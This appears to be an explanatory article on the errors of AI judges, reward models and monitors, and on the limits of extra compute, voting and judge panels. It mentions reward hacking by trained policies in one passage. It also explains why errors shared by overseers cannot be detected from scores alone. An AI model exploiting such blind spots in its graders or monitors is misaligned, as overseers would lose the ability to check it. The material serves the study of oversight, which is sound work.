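# Errors of AI judges and reward models that extra thinking time does not fix

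## AI overseers and the ways to give them more computing

An AI overseer is an AI system that grades, rewards or checks the output of another AI system, which is called the overseen model or, during training, the policy. Most overseers are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the two main kinds are judges and reward models. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict, a score or a preference on an answer. It often reads two answers side by side and names the better one. A reward model learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers, and developers use its score to train another model or to select among that model's answers. It usually scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score is treated as the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, compares the two kinds on that basis. The two kinds overlap,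 since some newer reward models write a critique before they give a score.

The practice of using a general chatbot model as a judge dates from 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. They put 80 two-part questions to six models and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with those of 58 expert-level human graders. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" is still used, as is the paper's list of faults, which includes a preference for whichever answer came first and a weakness at grading mathematics.

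The most familiar use of AI judges is still benchmarking, which means ranking models on a fixed set of tasks. Developers also use judges to choose among answers. They have a model attempt the same task many times and keep the attempt with the highest score, which helps only if the judge can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. At least one attempt had succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so choosing attempts with a perfect judge would have solved nearly all of them.

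In training, the policy writes answers, the overseer scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. An ordinary program can check the results for much of mathematics and programming, but it can't check an essay or a piece of advice. For those, developers still rely on reward models and judges, as Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). An overseer's mistakes do more harm in training than in a ranking, because the policy can learn to exploit them (reward hacking).

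Companies also use overseers to watch models at work. OpenAI described such a system in March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads completed sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents, including the agents' reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

### Ways to spend more on a verdict

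Inference compute is the computing a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. Models that solve problems have improved a great deal with more of it, which gives reason to hope that models that grade will too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, reported early evidence for this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They trained a reward model with 27 billion parameters to write its own grading principles and a critique before scoring. Its overall score on a set of benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sample to 71.0 with 32 samples added together. On one of the benchmarks, the 32 samples let it match a model with 671 billion parameters. If that held generally, a developer could improve oversight by using more computing on each query instead of training a far larger overseer.

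The simplest way to give an AI judge more computing is to let it reason for longer. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where a judge can check the steps. On knowledge and safety questions, it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

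Repeated judging means running the same judge several times and averaging the scores or taking a majority vote. Kwok and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score successful and failed attempts, then compared them in pairs. The successful attempt got the higher score in 74.7% of pairs after one run and in 77.4% after sixteen. Repetition can help only if the verdicts vary. A reward model that outputs only a number will normally give the same text the same number every time, so running it again adds no information.

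A judge can also look at several answers at once. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, describe a contest problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The right answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 gets 576. The open model GPT-OSS-20B scored one of its own wrong solutions twenty times in isolation and gave it 10 out of 10 nineteen times. When the same solution appeared in random groups of four, it got a 1 or a 2 seventeen times out of twenty. In one of these calls, the judge's reasoning began with the difference between the two final answers and traced it to the unjustified assumption. The gain presumably depends on such a disagreement, because a group of four solutions that all make the assumption would give the judge no such hint.

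Finally, a developer can add other models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of diverse models instead of a single judge. A panel adds more than computing, because each model has its own training and therefore different knowledge and faults.

### Why new information is a different purchase

A judge that searches the web, runs code or reads a reference answer (a known correct answer to compare against) may also use more computing, but it gains facts that neither the prompt nor its training gave it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) use information theory to explain why this matters: no amount of processing can recover a distinction that the input does not contain. The judge can also draw on knowledge from its training, but that knowledge has gaps.

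Their example is an answer about the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot had three retrieved passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When shown the passages, the same judge pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a collection of claims with source texts. The best judge without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775.

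In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to simple mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when it was prompted to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 had written that reference answer itself, in a separate call before seeing the answers it had to grade. The sample is small, but the improvement belongs with the gains from longer reasoning, because GPT-4 received no outside information and only made better use of its existing abilities.

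### Five sources of error and a test for each

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short history of the great fire of Hamburg, which broke out in 1842. The answer is vivid and well organised but dates the fire to 1848, and an AI judge gives it 9 out of 10. Such a miss is realistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) planted factual errors in answers and found that leading judges of the time, including GPT-4o, had more trouble as the errors became subtler. The remedy depends on why the judge missed the date, which cannot be determined from the score alone.

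One possibility is noise, the part of a judge's error that varies between runs on the same material. Repeating the judgment with nothing changed tests for it. If twelve of twenty runs on the Hamburg answer object to the date, the first score was bad luck and a majority vote will correct it. If all twenty return a 9, voting cannot change the score. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran this kind of test on two small OpenAI judges, with fifty runs on each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and it took eleven votes to recover the fifty-run verdict with 95% probability. The 13.6% figure probably overstates the noise, because the experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and one of the judges tended to favour whichever came first. A majority vote also recovers only the verdict the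 judge gives most often, which may be wrong.

Too little computing is a different fault. The judge has the information it needs, or could work it out, but settles on a verdict before doing so. Lengthening the judge's reasoning while keeping everything else the same tests for this fault. For example, the Hamburg answer might mention two paragraphs later that the rebuilding was well under way by 1845. A judge that writes out the timeline has a good chance of catching the contradiction. It may even have learned the correct date in training but retrieve it only when it checks the claims one at a time.

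Systematic bias is error that pushes verdicts the same way every time, for example towards longer answers or towards the answer in first position. Changing only an irrelevant cue can reveal it. Someone could rewrite the Hamburg answer in clumsy sentences while keeping every claim, including the 1848 date. If the score drops to 5 and the judge still doesn't flag the date, much of the original 9 was due to good prose. Repeating the same judgment does not reveal this kind of bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, by swapping the order of the answers to see whether the verdict followed. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly repeatable (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet both departed by more than ten percentage points from the even split between positions that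 an unbiased judge would show. The same study found almost no preference for longer answers in any of the 21, although length had been a prominent worry in 2023, so a list of cues to test needs updating. In a small trial by Yagubyan, rephrasing the judge's instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, so the wording of the instructions belongs on the list too.

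A judge is missing knowledge when its verdict depends on a fact or skill that it does not have and cannot derive from its input. The test is to supply the answer. Suppose a response dates a fire to 1848, and the judge does not object even after longer reasoning. If it does object once the prompt states that the fire happened in May 1842, it was missing the date.

This test can fail because the judge disregards the supplied line, or because it trusts a line that is wrong or incomplete. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges tend to stick to what they learned in training when a supplied reference contradicts it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had judges look for citations of technical standards that newer standards had replaced. Given a correct record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every fault. When the record had gaps and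 listed a replaced standard as still in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 fault in 24, compared with 23 in 24 when it had only the texts of the two documents.

The remaining source is shared lineage, where the overseer and the overseen model have a common base model, developer, training data or teacher model (a model whose outputs were used to train others). For example, OpenAI monitors its own coding agents with a model it also developed. Swapping in an unrelated judge tests for the effect of shared lineage. If three judges from the Hamburg chatbot's developer all pass the answer and a judge from another developer immediately objects, common training is the likely cause. Lineage can also matter through self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above others.

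However, switching to a judge from a different model family usually changes the judge's ability too. Buvanesh and colleagues had the small model Qwen3.5-4B solve contest mathematics and compared different judges of its solutions. Using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge instead of Qwen3.5-4B itself cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.17 to 0.07. But a larger Qwen model also did better than the self-judge, so part of the gain must come from ability rather than independence. A fairer comparison uses judges of similar quality. On programming problems, Google's Gemma-4-E4B had about as much persistent error as Qwen3.5-4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, so at least some of their mistakes were different.

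### Where the causes overlap

A positive result on one test does not rule out the other causes. For example, models of one lineage can lack the same fact. If a chatbot and its judge both learned from a source that wrongly dated the Hamburg fire to 1848, giving the judge the correct date will fix the verdict, and using an unrelated judge may fix it too. Both tests can come out positive because the judge's error comes from missing knowledge, and shared lineage explains why the chatbot lacks the same knowledge.

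Missing knowledge can also look like random noise. A judge that doesn't know whether a date is correct may object to it in some runs and not in others, so the repeat test will show a lot of variation. Averaging those runs gives a stable score that is still based on guesses. Bias and ignorance probably also reinforce each other, since a judge that cannot check a date has little to go on except how well the answer reads. These problems are a reason to run several tests on the same material and keep the results separate, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does with accuracy, sensitivity to answer order and the correlation of errors between judges.

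## What theory says about repeating a judgment

Suppose a judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. Its verdict can vary between runs, so each pair of answers has its own probability p that a single run will put the incorrect answer on top. Buvanesh and colleagues, whose contest problem appeared above, split this probability into two parts. Let Z be 1 when the judge misranks the pair and 0 when it ranks the pair correctly. The average of Z over many runs is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of Z² is p as well. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

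p = p² + p(1 − p).

Buvanesh and colleagues call the first term squared bias, because a perfect judge would average 0 and p is the distance from 0. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the verdict changes from run to run. It is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so a judge that always misranks a pair is as consistent as one that never does.

If each run independently misranks a pair with probability p, then p² is the probability that two runs both misrank it, and p(1 − p) is the probability that only the first does. A developer who knows the correct answers can therefore estimate how the error splits between these two terms from only two runs per pair.

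### A worked example

Suppose a judge ranks the two answers in each of 100 pairs. In each of 80 pairs, it picks the wrong answer with probability 0.3 per call. In each of the other 20, it does so with probability 0.7, perhaps because the wrong answer is better written. With one call per pair, the expected number of errors is 24 + 14 = 38, an error rate of 38%. The table shows what happens when the judge decides each pair by majority vote over several independent calls.

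| Calls per pair | Chance of misranking each of the 80 pairs | Chance of misranking each of the 20 pairs | Average squared bias | Average variance | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 17% | 9% | 26% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% | 19% | 2% | 21% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Voting removes nearly half of the error, entirely by lowering variance. Squared bias barely changes at first and ends slightly higher than it started. The 80 pairs contribute less and less to it, but the vote on the 20 bad pairs becomes almost certain to be wrong.

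Someone who saw only the votes could not tell the two groups of pairs apart, because about 70% of the votes go to the correct answer on the 80 pairs and about 70% go to the incorrect answer on the 20 pairs.

Voting over repeated calls helps on an item when a single call has a probability above one half of judging it correctly, and hurts when the probability is below one half. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that the accuracy voting approaches as calls are added depends only on how many items fall on each side of one half. An item at exactly one half stays a coin flip. This result assumes that the calls are independent once the item is fixed.

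Voting can also make a judge worse overall. Suppose it misranks 60 pairs with probability 0.15 and 40 pairs with probability 0.6. One call gives an error of 33%, and a majority vote over five calls lowers it to 29%. With 25 calls the error rises to 34%, and it approaches 40% as more calls are added. This happens because the error probability on the 40 harder pairs is close to one half, so voting increases their error slowly, and the increase continues after the other 60 pairs have little room to improve. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported this pattern for mixtures of easy and hard questions, as well as the opposite one, in which accuracy falls before it rises.

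### Predicting the gain from voting

Two labelled calls per item are enough to bound how much voting can change accuracy. Liu proves that a majority vote of three calls can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a sentence answered a question, with the randomness of its output set low. Two calls disagreed on about 0.6% of the items, which ruled out a gain of more than half a percentage point from three or five votes.

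Three votes are also guaranteed to help if pairs of calls with exactly one error are more than twice as common as pairs with two errors. Both of the invented judges above meet this condition, including the one that ends up at 40%, so a guarantee for three votes is of little use in predicting the result of 25.

More randomness can increase the accuracy gained by voting. When Liu raised the randomness setting of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 on a task of spotting duplicate questions, single-call accuracy fell, but the gain from five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 percentage points. Part of such a gain only recovers accuracy lost to the added randomness, so a developer should compare final accuracies rather than gains.

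Many systems average scores instead of counting votes, and the two methods can favor different answers even after many runs. Suppose a judge always gives the correct answer 7 out of 10. It gives the incorrect answer 10 in six runs out of ten, and 1 in the other four, when it finds the flaw. The incorrect answer wins the vote, but its average is only 6.4, so the correct answer wins on average score. Averaging gives weight to a strong objection even when it appears in a minority of runs. But *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that if a judge overrates wordy answers on average, averaging more scores will not correct the bias.

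Other judges accept or reject one answer at a time, and the developer submits one of the accepted answers. With enough candidates, the success rate approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that more votes lower this limit exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. A judge can therefore accept more wrong answers without lowering the limit, if its acceptance rate for correct answers grows by at least the same factor.

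Iyengar checked the condition on existing verdicts from eight language-model judges, assigning each call to one of the eight at random. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The first increase is proportionally larger, but the final success rate changed negligibly (between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points). On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points. The results differ because the judges shared their mistakes more widely on the mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

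### Correlated judges

Suppose that k judges score the same answer. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows. If ρ is 0, the variance falls as 1/k. If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half that of a single judge.

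The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise. Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, so the effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

As k grows, this approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's but removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel's scores are much steadier but hardly more accurate. By the same formula, two judges with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.5 independent ones, more than any number of judges with a correlation of 0.9.

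Repeated judging is a special case of the formula. Part of a judge's error on an answer is the same in every run, and the rest is noise. The correlation between the errors of two runs is the share of the error variance that comes from the fixed part. If that share is one half, the average of a thousand runs of the same judge is less accurate than the average of two judges with independent errors of the same size.

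The formula assumes that the judges have equal error variances and that the developer averages their scores. For majority votes among runs of one model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a related correction that estimates the correlation from the votes and uses it to predict the jury's accuracy. The value of ρ for a real panel has to be measured. In one test, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four judges.

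### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

In the Hamburg example, suppose three judges all give the answer 9 out of 10. The answer may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 because of the wrong date, in which case all three judges overrated it by 5 points. The scores are the same in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by treating each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding any amount h to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, and h can differ from answer to answer. Anything a developer could compute from the scores, including the disagreement between judges, also stays the same, even though the shared error has changed by h. This holds for any number of scores, so more judges or more runs cannot reveal the shared error.

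This matters only for errors that differ between answers. If the judges overrated every answer by 5 points, the ranking would be unaffected.

Disagreement within a panel reveals errors that individual judges make on their own, and developers sometimes treat it as a warning sign. But in the equal-variance model, the expected disagreement and the variance of the panel's average error always add up to σ², so for a given σ², less disagreement means a larger variance of the average error. For nine judges with an error variance of 1 and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.89 and the variance of the average error is 0.11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the disagreement drops to 0.22 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.78, seven times as high. Low disagreement may also mean that all the judges are accurate, and the two cases can't be told apart from the scores.

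A developer can find an error shared by all the judges only with outside evidence about quality or a further assumption about how the errors arise. But Afrin and Shihab show that random error in an outside measure looks exactly like a shared error, because it enters every comparison between the measure and a judge. Two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors.

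That assumption is hard to meet when the outside measures are also AI models. Afrin and Shihab compared scores from two models of different families that they had kept out of the panel. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to favour opposite answers.

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tries to estimate how far the outside measures share the judges' error instead of assuming that they don't. The method still counts an error as quality if it affects judges and outside measures equally. The paper also provides a test of whether a panel fits the method's assumptions. It applied the test to two real panels, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, and neither passed.

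### How many true labels a judge can replace

The most direct outside evidence is a set of true labels, usually from human experts. These labels are expensive, so developers would like to combine a few of them with many AI verdicts. The simplest way is to average the judge's verdicts over the large set, then add the average of label minus verdict on the small set. This correction removes the judge's average bias whatever its cause, but it is uncertain when estimated from few labels.

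Some such correction is necessary because a weak judge can rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right whenever the judge would be and sometimes when the judge would be wrong. Every additional correct answer then disagrees with the judge's, so if the judge marks the models by its own answers, the best model gets the lowest mark. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) give this example in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, then ask how far a judge can reduce the number of true labels needed.

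For yes-or-no verdicts, provably no unbiased method can use a judge to reduce the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then r² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. In that case, 500 labels are at best as useful as 1,000 would be without the judge, even with an unlimited number of verdicts.

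An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 answers. If the judge accepts 30 of the model's 100 wrong answers, it rejects the other 70, and its remaining 70 mistakes must be rejections of correct answers. However many wrong answers it accepts, half of its rejections are mistaken. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, which gives an r² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would also reach 90% agreement.

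The result applies to final verdicts, regardless of how much computation produced them. A vote over a thousand calls faces the same limit if the winning verdicts are no more accurate than the evaluated model. A better judge raises the limit, which reaches 4 for the standard correction if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

Dorner and colleagues checked the result with models available in 2024. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The proof also assumes that the developer picks the questions to label at random and does not model how the judge's accuracy varies between prompts. It does not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as many people who propose methods for AI oversight hope it will be.

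### When more answers make the choice worse

Developers can also use extra computing to generate more answers for the judge to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but also one that the judge badly overrates. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and show that the winner among K answers is then overrated on average by at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises this bound only from 2.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and the winner may still be better than before.

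*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) works out when the winner gets worse in a simplified setting. A statistical model learns from examples to predict a number, then generates k predictions for a new case. The judge rewards predictions for being close to its own estimate of the right number. A temperature setting controls how strongly the selection favours the highest reward.

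If the judge's target is close enough to the truth, the error falls steadily as k grows. With a perfect judge that always picks the option it rates highest, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/k². If the target is far enough from the truth, the error falls until some finite k and then rises.

For example, if the true value is 10 and the predictions scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a single prediction is about 2 too low on average. If the judge's target is 13, the prediction it rates highest out of ten averages about 10.3, which is close to the truth, but the one it rates highest out of a thousand is close to 13. Adding predictions moves the judge's selection closer to its target, even though that target is wrong.

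Weaker selection can limit the damage. Halder and Pehlevan find that one temperature works best for a fixed number of predictions, because following a judge with a flawed target too closely does harm. In their slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, they state more generally that selection helps, at least when it is weak, if higher rewards tend to go with smaller errors.

Halder and Pehlevan also looked for the same behaviour in small language models. When Mistral-7B-Instruct judged Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to school mathematics problems, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a specialised mathematics reward model as the judge, the error kept falling almost without interruption, but far more slowly than 1/k². The fitted exponent for Llama-3-8B in their slides was 0.187, compared with 2 in the simple model. They describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative,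 and the tests don't show how many samples would be best for a current judge.

### Longer reasoning can change the probabilities

The voting results depend on p being fixed for each pair, which is a reasonable assumption when a developer reruns the same judge with the same instructions. Longer reasoning, however, can change p itself.

In the example with 100 pairs, suppose that longer reasoning lowers the chance of misranking each of the 20 bad pairs from 0.7 to 0.4. The error of a single call falls only from 38% to 32%. But the judge now ranks each of those 20 pairs correctly more often than not, so the error of a majority vote of nine calls falls from 26% to 13%. Adding more votes now brings the error toward zero, whereas before the change no number of votes could bring it below 20%.

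In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that on certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones combined by majority vote. The proof concerns solving these problems and does not cover grading, but it does show that a developer can't assume one long judgment and many short ones are interchangeable uses of the same computing.

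Longer reasoning could also raise p. A judge might reason its way to accepting a plausible mistake, and if p rose from 0.4 to 0.6, voting would make the error nearly certain. If the judge lacks a fact that it cannot work out, p may not change. The theory does not predict which of these will happen, so the effect of longer reasoning has to be measured for each kind of judge and task.

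## Experiments that give the judge more computing

The most direct way to measure how extra computing affects a judge is to have it judge the same material with more runs or longer reasoning, and count its errors against known answers. This shows whether the errors fall and where they stop falling, but not why the rest remain, because a missing fact, a preference for polished prose or a wrong label in the test set would each keep the measured error above zero.

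### Models judging their own solutions

Buvanesh and colleagues, who split ranking error into squared bias and variance, also measured both in an experiment. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each wrote 128 solutions to every problem in three collections (contest mathematics, programming and puzzles). Each model then scored its own solutions repeatedly, and the solution with the highest average score became its final answer. A perfect judge would have picked a correct solution whenever the 128 included one.

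The experiment compared three ways of scoring. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one solution at a time. In V1, an earlier pairwise method, it sees two, and a tournament pairs solutions with similar scores so far. In SCORPIO, the method Buvanesh and colleagues propose, a program randomly divides the pool into groups of four, and the judge scores each group in one call. The program reshuffles the pool before each new round.

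On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the stronger rival. On programming, all three methods peaked at about the same level. But averaged over the six combinations of model and problem collection, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below what it would have reached by choosing a correct solution whenever the pool held one.

Variance generally fell with more rounds, while squared bias fell at first and then flattened. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds of SCORPIO, variance dropped by 19% to 28% and squared bias changed by at most 8%. Squared bias fell early on because averaging corrects occasional misrankings of pairs in which the correct solution has the higher average score.

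After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Buvanesh and colleagues fitted a curve to the falling variance, extrapolated it to an unlimited number of rounds and estimated that the share would reach 91% to 99%. This estimate is of limited use, because averaging over independent rounds eventually removes nearly all the variance for any judge, good or bad, and leaves almost entirely mistakes that recur. An excellent judge with one recurring mistake would reach the same share. The amount of remaining error matters more. After 20 rounds, Qwen3.5-4B still ranked 23% of its programming pairs wrongly, counting ties as errors.

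Squared bias in this sense includes every recurring mistake, whatever its cause, and some of it came from how the solutions were presented to the judge. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the same solutions, scoring them one at a time (pointwise) produced more squared bias than scoring them in random groups, so the model must have been able to avoid some of those mistakes. Groups of eight raised squared bias on programming, so larger groups were not always better. V1's matching of similar solutions gave lower squared bias than SCORPIO on programming, but higher variance.

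Comparison is especially useful when wrong solutions agree. On the contest problem described earlier, GPT-OSS-20B reached the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 solutions and the incorrect answer, 576, in 67, so picking the most common answer would have given the wrong result.

Both models are small, but Buvanesh and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model made eight attempts at each task and then chose one. The success rate of its chosen attempts levelled off about 9 points below the share of tasks on which at least one attempt had succeeded. The model compared summaries of the attempts, so some of the gap may come from details that the summaries left out. Better judging could also help newer models. On Terminal-Bench 4, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds raises the score of GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of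 Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.9. No one has yet measured how much of that gain a judge could recover.

Repeated judging improves accuracy before the plateau. In another experiment, the judge scored unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the program dropped the lowest-scoring quarter each time. Using up to three scoring rounds per stage instead of one raised the accuracy of the final answer by 2 to 6 points.

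When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's solutions, final accuracy after the same 20 rounds rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. Further rounds with the original judge had not produced such gains. Much of the improvement may have come from using a more capable judge rather than a more independent one.

### Getting more out of repeated verdicts

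Earlier work had made repetition look more promising. With 32 samples, the reward model that Liu and colleagues built at DeepSeek came within 0.3 points of GPT-4o. Sampling helped partly because each sample scores an answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, so a single sample often produces ties, and adding up 32 scores can separate answers much more finely. Liu and colleagues also found that some samples contained poor critiques, and trained a second reward model to recognise them and guide the vote.

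A preliminary test in the same work suggests that a judge's accuracy depends on choosing the right principles. On a set of hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% when it wrote its own first. It rose to 77.8% when Liu and colleagues kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts. For the smaller Gemma-2-27B, the corresponding figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. But the selection required knowing the correct verdicts, so the extra gain did not come from computing alone.

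A better rule for combining verdicts can also improve proof grading. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave AI judges an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, then compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human experts. Single runs of the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 85.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote over three runs did no better, at 84.7%. Passing a proof only if all three runs passed it raised agreement to 88.8%. This model tended to pass too many proofs, and requiring unanimity removed some of the passes it gave inconsistently. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which tends to grade harshly, unanimity did slightly worse than a majority vote.

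A developer needs labelled examples to learn which way a judge errs before choosing such a rule. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* presents a method that learns from a small labelled set how to turn the full pattern of votes, including how often the judge declares a tie, into a verdict. It gives more reliable verdicts than standard voting on translation and reward-model benchmarks. Findings from one labelled set may not hold for new material. When Grayzel repeated the proof-grading test on a second benchmark, the best and worst of three inexpensive judges swapped places. Iyengar advises remeasuring a judge's error rates whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

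### Where longer reasoning helps

*Hard2Verify* (2025) asks a judge to mark each step of a solution to a difficult, open-ended mathematics problem as correct or incorrect. It compared longer reasoning with repeated judging on this task. With longer reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's score for checking steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 61.5 to 74.6. GPT-5 also improved. Sampling GPT-OSS-20B many times and taking a majority vote on each step had little effect. The paper explains that each step has to be checked in turn, so one careful pass works better than many hurried ones. In terms of the theory, longer reasoning lowered the chance of error on particular steps, which voting over short runs cannot do.

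Longer reasoning made a similar difference in Grayzel's proof grading. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human decisions 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort and 84% at the highest setting. The 72% score was poor because most of the proofs deserved to fail, and a judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5% on a comparable sample. The 12-point gain comes from one exploratory sample of 200 proofs, but it is much larger than the usual difference between runs. Four runs at the highest setting on another sample ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%.

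Judges can also benefit from checking items one by one outside mathematics. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied whether judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves something out, which requires going through the consultation and looking for each point in the note. On 151 pairs of notes, the same prompt scored 0.546 with no reasoning and 0.669 with a high reasoning budget. The uncertainty in the gain is wide (0.059 to 0.189), and the higher score was still about a third below the maximum.

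Systems that write proofs now use a lot of computing to check them. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters that checks and rewrites its own proofs. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a typical check took 28,700 tokens, compared with 106,000 for a first attempt at a proof. The system was successful, but these figures don't show how much the length of the checks contributed to its success.

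*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one model to propose possible errors in a proof and another to decide whether each one is real. With extra computing, the first model can break the proof into ever smaller pieces and search each of them, which may turn up errors that a reading of the whole proof would miss. The second model uses extra computing to take repeated votes on each proposed error, up to 30 in the tests. Its performance stabilizes once there are enough votes, and more votes cannot catch errors that the first model never proposed.

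### One judge improving and getting worse at once

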